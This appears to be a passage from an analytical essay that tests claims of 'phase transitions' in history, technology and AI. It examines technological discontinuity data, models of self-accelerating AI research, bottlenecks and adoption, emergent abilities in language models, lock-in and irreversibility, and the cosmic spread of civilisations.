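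Lists compiled in earlier centuries would be a better test. If history is approaching a fixed date, an old list should point to roughly the same date as a modern one, but if the pattern comes from how compilers choose milestones, the old list should point to a date soon after it was made. Henry Adams's phases, which in 1909 pointed to 1921, suggest that selection causes the pattern, though one example is weak evidence. Removing the latest entries from a modern list would not help, because its compiler also chose the older entries while looking back from the present. Researchers could instead set a rule for what counts as a milestone, such as a tenfold rise in energy use per person, before they look up any dates.

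## Technological change and artificial intelligence

Premise 4 is that some present technology is nearing a threshold past which change becomes much faster. Hanson's forecast from earlier transitions cannot test this, because it uses no information about any particular technology. Studies of past inventions are more useful, since they show how often progress has jumped. A precise version of the claim for artificial intelligence is that AI systems that do AI research speed up their own improvement.

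### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looked for jumps in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. For each new record, AI Impacts extended the earlier trend and counted how many years early the record had come. Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, which is a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and jumps of at least 100 years large. A jump is "robust" if it lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

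Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and 12 (32 per cent of all the trends) had one that was both large and robust. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 32 per cent is more like an upper limit than an estimate for technology in general. In an average trend, large robust jumps made up about 14 per cent of progress.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a technology with a real threshold and a huge jump in power. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how explosives went from about half the power of the same weight of TNT to about twice over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, had about 4,500 times the power of the same weight of TNT, which AI Impacts counts as some 7,000 years of progress. Grace lists several possible reasons for the jump: the bomb used a newly discovered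 source of energy, the United States spent about $23 billion on it in 2018 dollars, and it depended on a chain reaction, which dies out unless there is enough material in one place.

Physicists could calculate much of a nuclear bomb's behaviour before anyone built one. With steam power, the machines came before the theory. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the limits on the efficiency of such engines, and the early machines wasted most of their fuel and improved slowly. AI is more like steam in this respect, because developers can predict some effects of building larger models but still find most improvements by trial and error.

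To get a less selective sample, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list for *A prior for technological discontinuities*. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had shown a discontinuity at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24 per cent of the technologies, well above the roughly 5 per cent that some people had assumed in debates about AI. He guessed that about a third of the 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

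For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large, robust jump to about 30 per cent, with a 2 per cent chance each year if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. He admitted he had no principled method for this adjustment. Together, these figures imply a chance of about 10 per cent within 20 years. Wikipedia's editors did not choose their list with jumps in mind, which is an advantage over AI Impacts' sample, but Sempere suspected that his own interest in jumps led him to see too many. His rate covers jumps at any time in a technology's history. The chance of a jump just when AI takes over AI research could be much lower, or higher if there is a special reason to expect one then.

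### How the measure makes a jump

An invention can be a jump on one measure and ordinary progress on another. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives for the same effect, although AI Impacts considers the evidence on cost weak. The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, put the speed of short messages about 2,000 years ahead of the trend. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

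The choice of curve matters as much as the choice of quantity. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which matched their growth better. The hyperbola reached infinity in the late 1860s, but nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* until about forty years after its launch.

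Gradual progress can also cause a jump once it reaches the level a task requires. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes became faster every year, but they could not break the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 an aeroplane made the crossing at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace points out that an observer could have forecast such jumps by watching the separate trends. AI might produce similar jumps when systems that have been improving for years become reliable enough to do a job without supervision.

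Jumps often come at the start of faster progress. The rate of progress changed fairly sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump, though Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43, without a clear jump in the number of books. Such a change in growth rate is closer to what Hanson means by a new growth mode than any sudden jump is.

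Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes large ones much rarer in fast-moving fields. A 100-year jump is one doubling for a quantity that doubles every century, but an increase of about 10³⁰ times for one that doubles every year. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in computer chess or image recognition, but in such fast fields this is weak evidence of smooth progress. In the discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one participant considered a secret American project costing $1 trillion, about 10,000 times as much as the AI projects of the time. Such a project would have put AI computing slightly less than four years ahead of its trend.

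Another participant objected that almost anything looks continuous with enough hindsight, and asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. Sempere answered that he had classed radar as a jump even though engineers built several intermediate versions during the war. The objection still matters for planning, because people get no warning from smooth progress that only specialists know about.

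### From Fermi's reactor to automated research

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, compares AI that improves itself with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a Chicago stadium in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces in the next generation. The reaction fades if this factor is below 1 and grows by itself if it is above 1. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Fermi raised the factor to 1.0006. The radioactivity then doubled every two minutes, and he shut the reactor down after 28 minutes, when it had risen about 16,000-fold.

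In the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, improvements to AI take the place of neutrons. If each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, progress sustains itself. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described such a process, arguing that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design still better machines, because designing machines is intellectual work. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this process recursive self-improvement, even when people still do almost all the work.

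Such a broad definition makes the claim hard to test. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that some definitions would cover almost any technology in human history, since people have always used tools to make better tools. It therefore distinguishes a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes its later input, from self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems can speed up AI progress on their own, without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Feedback can exist without being self-sustaining, as in a nuclear reactor with a multiplication factor of 0.9, where the chain reaction dies out.

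The reactor also shows that crossing a threshold can be undramatic, because how fast a self-sustaining process grows depends on how far past the threshold it is. At a factor of exactly 1, the radioactivity would have stayed level. At 1.0003, it would have doubled about every four minutes instead of every two. Fermi's reaction was slow because it depended on the small share of neutrons that emerge seconds after the others. If he had raised the factor by roughly another 0.65 per cent, the reaction could have continued without those late neutrons and grown far too quickly to control.

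The comparison with Fermi's reactor is misleading in one way, because Fermi set the multiplication factor with a control rod and the number of neutrons did not change it. In AI research, the systems being improved also do the research, which strengthens the feedback, but the easiest discoveries get used up, which weakens it. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the balance between these effects as an open question about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment".

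### The condition for acceleration

A simple model of research shows what the answer depends on. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much a given set of computer chips can do with it, and let R be the amount of research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c·Rᴸ/Aᴮ

where c is a constant. L measures how much additional effort helps. If L is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate, and L is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. B measures how quickly further progress gets harder. With a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI, R stays constant and growth slows as A rises.

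Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(L − B). If L is larger than B, each improvement raises the growth rate, and progress accelerates without more people or chips. If L is smaller than B, progress slows down even though AI does all the work, so full automation is not enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

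If L − B is 0.2, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15 per cent, so the next doubling takes 13 per cent less time. If the first takes a year, the second takes 0.87 years and the third 0.76. This growth is hyperbolic, and any number of doublings fits into about 7.7 years. If L − B is −0.2, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last. The table gives the total time for several numbers of doublings when the first takes a year.

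| L − B | 5 doublings (years) | 10 doublings (years) | 20 doublings (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.02 | 4.9 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| −0.02 | 5.1 | 10.7 | 22.9 |
| −0.2 | 6.7 | 20.2 | 100.9 |

The rows for 0.02 and −0.02 are on opposite sides of the threshold, but they differ by only about a year after ten doublings, when the software is a thousand times better. The time taken changes gradually across the threshold. An observer who saw the first few doublings could not tell which side the process was on, and the difference becomes large only if many more doublings are possible. If software can improve by at most another thousandfold, even an L − B of 0.2 shortens the total time only from 10 years to 5.8, though the last doubling takes less than four months.

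The part that AI plays in research could also serve as a control parameter in the model, because it can change while L and B, which describe the nature of the research, need not change much. Suppose that doubling AI's contribution alone multiplies total research effort by 2ˢ, where s is 0 if AI contributes nothing and 1 if it does everything. Progress then accelerates once s exceeds B/L. The threshold is 0.5 if L/B is 2 and about 0.83 if L/B is 1.2. If L/B is below 1, no amount of automation is enough. If someone can estimate L/B, this is the kind of claim that premise 4 requires, with a quantity to watch and a definite threshold.

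### Estimates of the feedback

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated this ratio for several kinds of software by comparing the past growth of research effort with the improvement it brought. For the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records, they found a ratio of about 0.8, below the threshold. Their estimates for some other kinds of software were above 1 but less certain. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth reviewed such evidence in 2025 and concluded that feedback from automated research could outweigh the growing difficulty of making discoveries, even without more chips.

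These estimates fall on both sides of 1, the ratio at which each doubling takes as long as the last. If L is 0.6, each doubling takes 11 per cent longer than the last at a ratio of 0.8, and 7 per cent less time at a ratio of 1.2. The data could easily be wrong by more than the gap between those ratios. The number of people working on a program is a crude measure of effort. Computing power also grew over the same years, so some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from larger experiments, in which case the true ratio is lower. Nobody knows whether AI researchers would run into diminishing returns at the same rate as people.

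Evidence from 2026 is more about how much research AI does, and how fast, than about the ratio. In September, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. If so, s could approach 1 within a few years. But each improvement may be harder than the last even for an AI system that can carry out a long project alone, so the forecast does not show which side of the threshold AI research would then be on.

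Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress. This is evidence against the view that a runaway process has already begun, but AI could still be helping a great deal. If L is 0.6, effective research effort has to rise 3.2-fold to double the pace, so AI could have tripled the effective effort of Anthropic's researchers without producing a twofold acceleration. A twofold acceleration would not have proved that growth was self-sustaining either, because AI companies have also been adding chips and staff. A company could test this more directly by holding one team's staff and chips constant for a year or two while the team's AI tools improved, and seeing whether the team's rate of progress kept rising.

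### Bottlenecks

The model treats research effort as a single quantity, but a project usually needs several inputs at once. In a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, Ege Erdil argued that mathematics is one input to a process with perhaps hundreds of bottlenecks, so automating all of mathematics would not suddenly produce a stream of new technologies. His colleague Matthew Barnett expected faster change, but was only 70 to 80 per cent sure that the economy would grow by more than 30 per cent a year even if AI matched people at everything and was affordable. Erdil's median forecast for when growth would exceed 5 per cent a year over a few years was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

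Some of Erdil's evidence is out of date. He thought AI was improving slowly at long practical tasks and mentioned that Claude had needed about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game. AI agents have improved a lot since then. He also said he had been too pessimistic about progress in mathematics and about the revenue of AI companies. But the argument about bottlenecks does not depend on what AI could do in 2025.

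If AI does half of the steps in a project instantly and people take as long as before over the rest, the project goes twice as fast. At 90 per cent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Strict bottlenecks therefore delay the acceleration but also make it more abrupt, because most of the gain comes from automating the last few steps. The acceleration would stay limited for decades if people kept doing a few steps for that long, but modest early gains would not mean that later gains would be modest too.

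The most discussed bottleneck in AI research is computing power for experiments. Suppose research effort depends equally on researchers and chips, so doubling the number of researchers alone multiplies it by only √2. If AI systems do the research and the number of chips is fixed, progress then accelerates only if L/B is above 2, and few estimates are that high. Davidson and Eth reply that AI researchers could work around the shortage, for example by running smaller experiments. Better software also reduces the computing power that many experiments need, which would partly make up for the lack of new chips. The reply is weakest for methods that work only in very large models, because testing them on small ones may be misleading.

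### Slow adoption

A second group of critics accepts that AI may improve quickly but doubts that society will change as fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that new methods must first be turned into useful products, and that people and organisations must then change how they work. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned their buildings and the flow of work around many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

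Defenders of a threshold can answer that automated AI research needs almost no adoption, because a few companies can use their own systems as soon as they work, without waiting for hospitals or factories. That is a good reply for the research process, but it does not help much with the economy, because Premise 1 is about growth in world output, which depends on whether millions of organisations use the technology. AI research could pass its threshold while economic growth rose only gradually over decades, much as a society in the models of conformity can pass a tipping point and still take generations to change.

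How much slow adoption matters depends on what the improved systems can do. Sufficiently capable AI, unlike electric motors, might do much of the work of redesigning a factory, or let new firms replace old ones that are slow to adapt. But new firms still need customers, permits, buildings and machines. Slow adoption is therefore a strong objection to forecasts that the economy will soon double every few weeks, but a weaker one to the claim that AI research may accelerate sharply.

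### A threshold that people can avoid

People choose most of the quantities in the phase-transition model, although its language can make technological change seem to happen whatever they do. Companies decide how many chips to buy and how much research to hand over to AI, and governments can limit both. Fermi likewise chose how far to let his chain reaction go before stopping it. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), an article for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, describes AI as approaching "a critical threshold" but adds that crossing it "is not inevitable".

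Competition makes stopping hard, because a company or country that holds back may fall behind one that does not. Unlike temperature, though, this pressure comes from the situation that companies and governments are in, which agreements or laws can change. The word "self-sustaining" can also mislead, because acceleration without *growth* in outside inputs still needs the existing inputs, including electricity, working chips and people who maintain them. As long as people control these inputs, they can slow or stop the process, just as a control rod stops a reactor that is past its threshold. But they have to act in time, and the table above suggests that the early stages may look ordinary.

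### Jumps inside a neural network

Researchers also speak of phase transitions inside AI systems. Some tasks seem to go from impossible to easy once a language model passes a certain size, and Jason Wei and colleagues called such skills emergent abilities in 2022. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how the tasks are scored. Steady improvement on single steps looks like a sudden new ability when researchers count only complete solutions. For example, a model with an 80 per cent chance of getting each step of a 20-step problem right solves the whole problem about 1 per cent of the time. If its chance on each step rises to 90 per cent, it solves the problem about 12 per cent of the time, rising to 36 per cent at 95 and 82 per cent at 99.

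Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a jump in performance that was not produced by the scoring method. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to write like Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated the training five times. The model's prediction error fell smoothly. But the average length of the correct words it wrote rose along an S-shaped curve from about 1.5 to about 2.5 characters. The number of different misspelled words peaked near step 250 of 600 and then collapsed, and the word "you" replaced the fragments "y" and "yo".

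The same criticism probably applies here. Hong and Hong counted a word as correct only if it appeared in the Shakespeare text, so a word with one wrong letter usually got no credit. Steady improvement on single letters would then make longer words appear rather suddenly, for the same reason that success on 20-step problems does. They also used only one size of model, so they could not test whether the change gets sharper as the number of parts grows, as a phase transition should.

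Better evidence comes from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, learns the general rule. Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel analysed a simple two-layer network that learns a kind of arithmetic. They describe memorising and generalising as competing states, with the network passing from one to the other through a first-order transition. The term has its full physical meaning here, because a known quantity jumps and a mechanism explains the jump.

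None of this implies an abrupt change in society. Customers use the finished model, so they do not see the jumps that occur during training. A large model also learns thousands of skills, and if each appears suddenly but at a different time, overall ability still rises smoothly. The jumps that come from scoring may matter more outside the laboratory than the real ones inside it. If an employer needs all 20 steps of a task done correctly, a system that gets 90 per cent of single steps right is of little use, but one that gets 99 per cent right is very useful.

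### A claimed phase transition in intelligence

Other work applies the physics to AI and civilisation as a whole without the measurements that would support it. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) supposes that some condition α can push an AI system from a safe state into a distant, harmful one. Perrier acknowledges that what α stands for is a matter of debate and suggests computing power or the strength of attacks on the system, among other things. The paper's mathematical example also lacks the jump from a safe state to a distant one that its main result assumes. In the example, the system settles at the lowest nearby point of the landscape x³ − αx. When α is positive, that point is at x = √(α/3), which is close to zero if α is small and moves away gradually as α rises. When α is negative, the system has no resting state.

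*Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution* (Williams, 2025) argues that civilisation will settle into competition and central control if artificial general intelligence arrives first, but into cooperation if it is preceded by "decentralized collective intelligence", a cooperative network of many intelligent agents. Williams calls this change an intelligence phase transition and holds that it is irreversible past a critical point. The paper therefore recommends that governments delay artificial general intelligence and speed up decentralized collective intelligence.

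The order parameter is S, the degree to which intelligence is centralised, but Williams gives no way to measure it. S changes at a rate f(S, λ), where λ stands for outside constraints such as regulation. Almost any history would fit this equation, because Williams does not specify f or give values for the two thresholds at which S is supposed to become locked in. Williams proposes simulations and historical studies to test the theory but reports no results from them.

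Two of the formulas are specific enough to check, and neither produces the claimed effect as written. In one, the share x of cooperating agents changes at the rate x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D), where P_C and P_D are the rewards for cooperating and competing. If the rewards are fixed, x follows an ordinary S-curve, which has no threshold. The behaviour with the higher reward takes over even if only 1 per cent of agents adopt it at the start, and if the rewards later reverse, so does the outcome. The order of arrival would matter if cooperation brought the higher reward only when enough others cooperated, but Williams does not include such a condition.

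In the other formula, newcomers join the centralised or the decentralised network in proportion to the connections each already has. If the centralised network has 60 per cent of the connections, on average 60 per cent of newcomers join it and its share stays about the same. A monopoly would require the larger network to attract a greater share of newcomers than its share of connections. If newcomers joined in proportion to the square of each network's connections, for instance, the larger network would attract 69 per cent of them and its share would keep growing. Researchers could study whether AI works like this by tracking the share of AI computing power, users or revenue that goes to the largest companies. If there were a threshold of the kind Williams describes, companies below a certain share would tend to shrink and those above it would tend to grow, whatever the quality of their products.

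## Irreversibility, leverage and the far future

Premise 5 is that planning should allow for change that is abrupt, hard to foresee and hard to reverse. People who accept it tend to conclude that society should avoid changes it could never undo, that small actions matter most near a threshold, and that nobody can say anything useful about life after it. Each conclusion relies on a property that only some transitions have.

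### Changes that cannot be undone

The case for caution is partly arithmetic. Suppose a new technology has a 60 per cent chance of making society better off by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance of making it worse off by 10. If society must choose now and can never go back, adopting the technology gains 2 units on average. If society loses 1 unit by waiting for better evidence, and adopts the technology only if that evidence is favourable, it gains 5 on average. Waiting would have little point if people could easily abandon a bad technology, because they could try it straight away. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar argument in 1974 about developing wild land.

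Treating an abrupt change as hard to reverse tacitly assumes hysteresis, which continuous transitions lack, as does Hansen and Prescott's model of industrialisation. In the climate, too, abruptness and irreversibility do not always occur together. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, point out that the loss of an ice sheet is irreversible but slow on human timescales. Arctic summer sea ice, the first climate tipping point that scientists proposed, seems to shrink in proportion to warming and to be able to recover.

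Over very long periods, refusing to change can also be irreversible. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), Baum, Armstrong and colleagues define a long-term trajectory as the path civilisation takes over the whole future in which it could exist. They describe four types, in which civilisation stays much as it is, suffers a catastrophe, transforms itself through technology, or expands into space. They consider the first unlikely to last, especially because of slow astronomical changes such as the brightening of the Sun, which will probably make the Earth uninhabitable within a billion years or so. A civilisation that avoided every irreversible step, including leaving the Earth, would eventually lose all its options.

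Extinction is the clearest irreversible outcome, and we can recognise that it is permanent without a theory of thresholds. Survivors of a collapse, by contrast, could probably start farming again, since it began independently in several regions, but industry might be harder to rebuild without easily mined coal.

The strongest claims of permanence concern lock-in, a state of civilisation that persists for a very long time and is hard to leave. Economists use the word for a milder condition that resembles hysteresis, because people would still switch to an alternative with a large enough advantage. In 1985 Paul David argued that typists were stuck with the QWERTY keyboard because everyone had learned it, though Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later found little evidence that the rival layout was better.

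In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill warns that one set of values could come to dominate the world indefinitely. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make this possible, because an institution run by AI could store its goals digitally, correct copying errors and enforce those goals for millions of years. Hysteresis alone would not make a regime this lasting. An experimenter can always reverse the field around a magnet, but a locked-in regime would itself control the conditions that might end it.

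Even a small yearly chance of failure adds up over such periods. A regime with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending each year has an even chance of lasting about 700 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk below about one in 1.4 million. Defenders of the idea can reply that past regimes fell because rulers died, successors disagreed or rivals invaded, and that AI could remove these causes. That is a good reply for known causes, but a forecast of near-permanence also requires confidence that all the unknown causes together are extremely unlikely, and there is no historical basis for that confidence.

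### Small actions near a threshold

The idea that small actions can determine the outcome of a large change owes much to Ilya Prigogine, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1977 for his work on systems far from equilibrium. In such a system, a gradual change in outside conditions can lead to a point, which Prigogine called a bifurcation, where the existing state becomes unstable and two or more new ones become possible. In a heated fluid, for example, a tiny fluctuation determines whether a given roll turns clockwise or anticlockwise. In *Order Out of Chaos* (1984), Prigogine and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers extended the idea to society. They found hope in it, because individual action can matter, but also a threat, because no permanent rules guarantee security.

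Immanuel Wallerstein applied this to the capitalist world economy, which he dated from the sixteenth century. In normal times, he argued, the system returns towards equilibrium, so even great revolutions change less than their leaders hope. But the costs of labour, materials and taxes rise over the centuries and reduce profits. Wallerstein thought this had brought the system into a structural crisis by the 1970s. He expected it to give way by about 2050, either to another hierarchical system or to a more equal and democratic one, and thought small efforts during the crisis could decide which.

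In the conformity model described earlier, an incentive of bh = 0.001 raises the share of adopters from 50 per cent to 50.1 per cent when conformity is weak (bJ = 0.5), and to about 57 per cent when conformity is at its critical value (bJ = 1).

Near a threshold, everyone else's actions also have more effect, which makes the result of any one action hard to predict. Suppose that 100 other groups each push as hard as the first, in directions chosen at random, and that the sum of all the pushes decides the outcome. The others' combined push is typically ten times as large as one group's, so the first group raises the chance of its preferred outcome only from 50 to about 54 per cent. Four percentage points would still be a very large influence over the future of civilisation, and Wallerstein's conclusion still holds if the group knows which way its action pushes. Its average gain falls to 0.8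 points if it is right about that only 60 per cent of the time, and to zero if it is right half the time.

Knowing the direction is the hard part. In 1914 Gavrilo Princip shot the heir to the Austrian throne because he wanted the South Slavs to be free of Austrian rule. A South Slav state emerged four years later, but only after a world war that killed millions and that he had not set out to cause. Even systems with well-known physics can respond unpredictably. Kopp and colleagues cite a climate model in which a major system of Atlantic currents collapses in only some runs, although greenhouse gases follow the same path in all of them.

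The argument for acting near a threshold also assumes that more than one outcome is possible. A speck of dust can make superheated water boil, but it doesn't affect the steam's properties. If a social transition resembles boiling, a small group may be able to bring it forward or delay it without changing where it leads. Wallerstein avoids this problem by assuming two possible successors to capitalism, but he gives no measured threshold for judging how close the choice is. Profits have also not clearly fallen as he expected. In the United States, after-tax corporate profits were a larger share of national income in the 2010s than in the 1980s.

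### Predicting what comes after

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the best-known argument that people cannot see past a great transition. In a 1993 essay, he predicted that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity because he thought existing models of the future would stop working there. If people cannot foresee what much more intelligent minds will do, they cannot predict what will happen once such minds exist.

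Someone who cannot predict a mind's choices can sometimes still predict their results. A weak chess player cannot guess a grandmaster's moves but can confidently predict who will win. Similarly, in physics, the new phase after a transition is often well understood. Steam at low pressure obeys a simpler law than liquid water does, and the moment when superheated water boils is much harder to predict than the state that follows.

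Physicists studying boiling water have seen steam before, and they know that the same molecules obey the same laws in both phases. A forecaster of civilisation also needs something that stays the same across the transition. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014), the physicist S. Jay Olson uses the limits of physics. He assumes that after something like Vinge's singularity, technology advances very quickly until it reaches those limits. He can then calculate how fast a civilisation could spread through space, even without knowing how its members think.

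We can infer much less from physical limits about what such a civilisation would value, or whether life in it would be good. Someone in 1700 who knew how much energy coal contains could have estimated how much work machines might one day do, but would have had no obvious way to predict that families would have fewer children as they grew richer. Vinge's horizon is therefore more convincing for the questions that matter most to planners than for questions about energy and speed.

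Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Save 2050*, are far more optimistic about prediction. They suggest that AI, economic growth and environmental damage may all reach critical limits in the same period, and propose a worldwide forecasting system so that society can see its choices before "an irreversible transition". One of their sample questions is about the weather and rush-hour traffic in Beijing on the evening of 5 July 2050. No system could forecast that evening's weather decades ahead, because small errors in measuring the atmosphere ruin any daily forecast within a few weeks. Climate scientists can, however, estimate how hot July evenings will usually be. Knowledge of a new phase of civilisation is likely to be similarly general, just as physicists can calculate the pressure of steam without knowing where any molecule is.

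Vinge's argument also conflicts with Wallerstein's, because people who can say nothing about what lies beyond a threshold have no reason to push for one outcome over another, however much influence they have.

### A phase transition of the galaxy

Some astronomers and physicists describe the cosmic future as a phase transition in a more literal sense. One reason is Fermi's paradox, the puzzle that nobody has found any sign of extraterrestrials even though a spacefaring civilisation could have spread across the galaxy long ago. *An Astrophysical Explanation for the Great Silence* (Annis, 1999) estimates that this spread would take about 100 million years, in a galaxy about 10 billion years old.

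Annis's explanation is gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, enormously powerful flashes of radiation. Astronomers observe about 300 a year among roughly a billion galaxies, or one per galaxy every 3 million years. Annis argues that bursts were more common in the past and estimates that our galaxy now has one about every 220 million years. He assumes that each burst kills most land life throughout the galaxy and that land animals need about 200 million years to evolve intelligence. On these assumptions, intelligent life could not have arisen until recently. He predicts that it will fill the galaxy in another 100 million years.

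Annis's claim is more definite than most claims about phase transitions in history. The control parameter is the average time between bursts, and the order parameter could be the share of the galaxy with intelligent life. But Annis defines a phase transition as a suppressing force weakening below a threshold, which requires no feedback. In his account, planets do not influence one another until colonisation begins.

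The threshold is also less sharp than Annis suggests, because bursts happen at random. Two billion years ago, by his figures, they were about 100 million years apart on average. Even then, about one interval in seven would have lasted at least 200 million years. Adding up these chances over the galaxy's history gives four or five such intervals before the present one. Intelligence could have arisen in any of them on a planet that already had complex life, and Fermi's paradox would return.

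*On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (Vukotić and Ćirković, 2007) explains that the change might last because, once catastrophes are rare enough, a species can develop technology between two of them and protect itself from the next. *Astrobiological Phase Transition* (Ćirković and Vukotić, 2008) describes a simulation of a billion stars in which each catastrophe had a fixed chance of resetting evolution on any planet. When that chance was high, the number of planets that had produced intelligent life rose in steps instead of smoothly.

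The simulation does not include colonisation, so it cannot show how quickly the galaxy would fill. Ćirković and Vukotić call the duration of the transition "completely speculative", though they expect it to take between one million and 100 million years. They also acknowledge that researchers disagree about how close a burst must be to endanger life. If bursts are deadly only at short range, they cannot hold back life across a whole galaxy, and some other catastrophe would have to do so.

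### Civilisations as bubbles

Olson applies the mathematics of first-order transitions to the whole universe. Civilisations that expand in all directions take the place of bubbles of a new phase. They appear at random places, grow at a steady speed and eventually meet. In the simplest case, space is static, f civilisations appear per unit of volume and time, and each spreads at speed v.

To find how much of space is still empty at time t, consider a single point. A civilisation that appeared at time s has had t − s years to spread, so it can have reached the point only if it began within a distance of v(t − s). The volume within that distance is (4/3)πv³(t − s)³. Multiplying by f and adding up all starting times from 0 to t gives (π/3)fv³t⁴, the average number of civilisations that could have reached the point. Since they appear independently, the chance that none has done so, which is also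 the empty fraction of space, is

exp(−(π/3)fv³t⁴)

Space is 90 per cent empty when (π/3)fv³t⁴ equals 0.105, and 10 per cent empty when it equals 2.303, about 21.9 times as much. Because the expression grows with the fourth power of time, the second value takes about 2.16 times as long to reach as the first (the fourth root of 21.9). If a tenth of space is full after 5 billion years, nine-tenths is full after another 5.8 billion. Faster or more frequent civilisations would shorten both times without changing their ratio.

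The expansion of the universe makes the change even more gradual. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) shows that in a universe whose expansion is governed by matter, the corresponding expression grows only as the square of time if civilisations can appear from the start. The table gives each date as a multiple of the date when space is 90 per cent empty.

| Space still empty (%) | Static universe | Expanding universe dominated by matter |
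|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 90 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.60 | 2.56 |
| 10 | 2.16 | 4.67 |
| 1 | 2.57 | 6.61 |

Even a transition with the geometry of bubbles in a first-order transition can therefore take longer than the whole period before it became noticeable.

Kipping nevertheless calls the filling of the universe a "rapid and broad phase transition". The word "rapid" better describes how the filled fraction changes as expanding civilisations become more common. Estimates of how common they are could differ by many powers of ten, yet a tenfold increase is enough to take the universe from half full to 99.9 per cent full. With expansion at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full today if only about one galaxy in a million had produced such a civilisation since 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang.

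The change could still be sudden at any one place. In static space, people a billion light years from a civilisation that expands at 99 per cent of the speed of light would see the first light from it only about 10 million years before its probes arrived. Olson assumes that visible engineering begins some time after the probes reach a region. If that delay were 20 million years, the probes would arrive before any light from the engineering, so people would have no warning.

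Kipping treats each galaxy's change to the new phase as permanent without deriving this. Olson does not derive it either, but reasons that every expanding civilisation already has the best possible technology, so no better-equipped rival can take its territory. That makes conquest less likely but does not rule out collapse from within. The rate at which civilisations appear is also uncertain, and Olson's follow-up paper, *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), describes its figure as a rough approximation.

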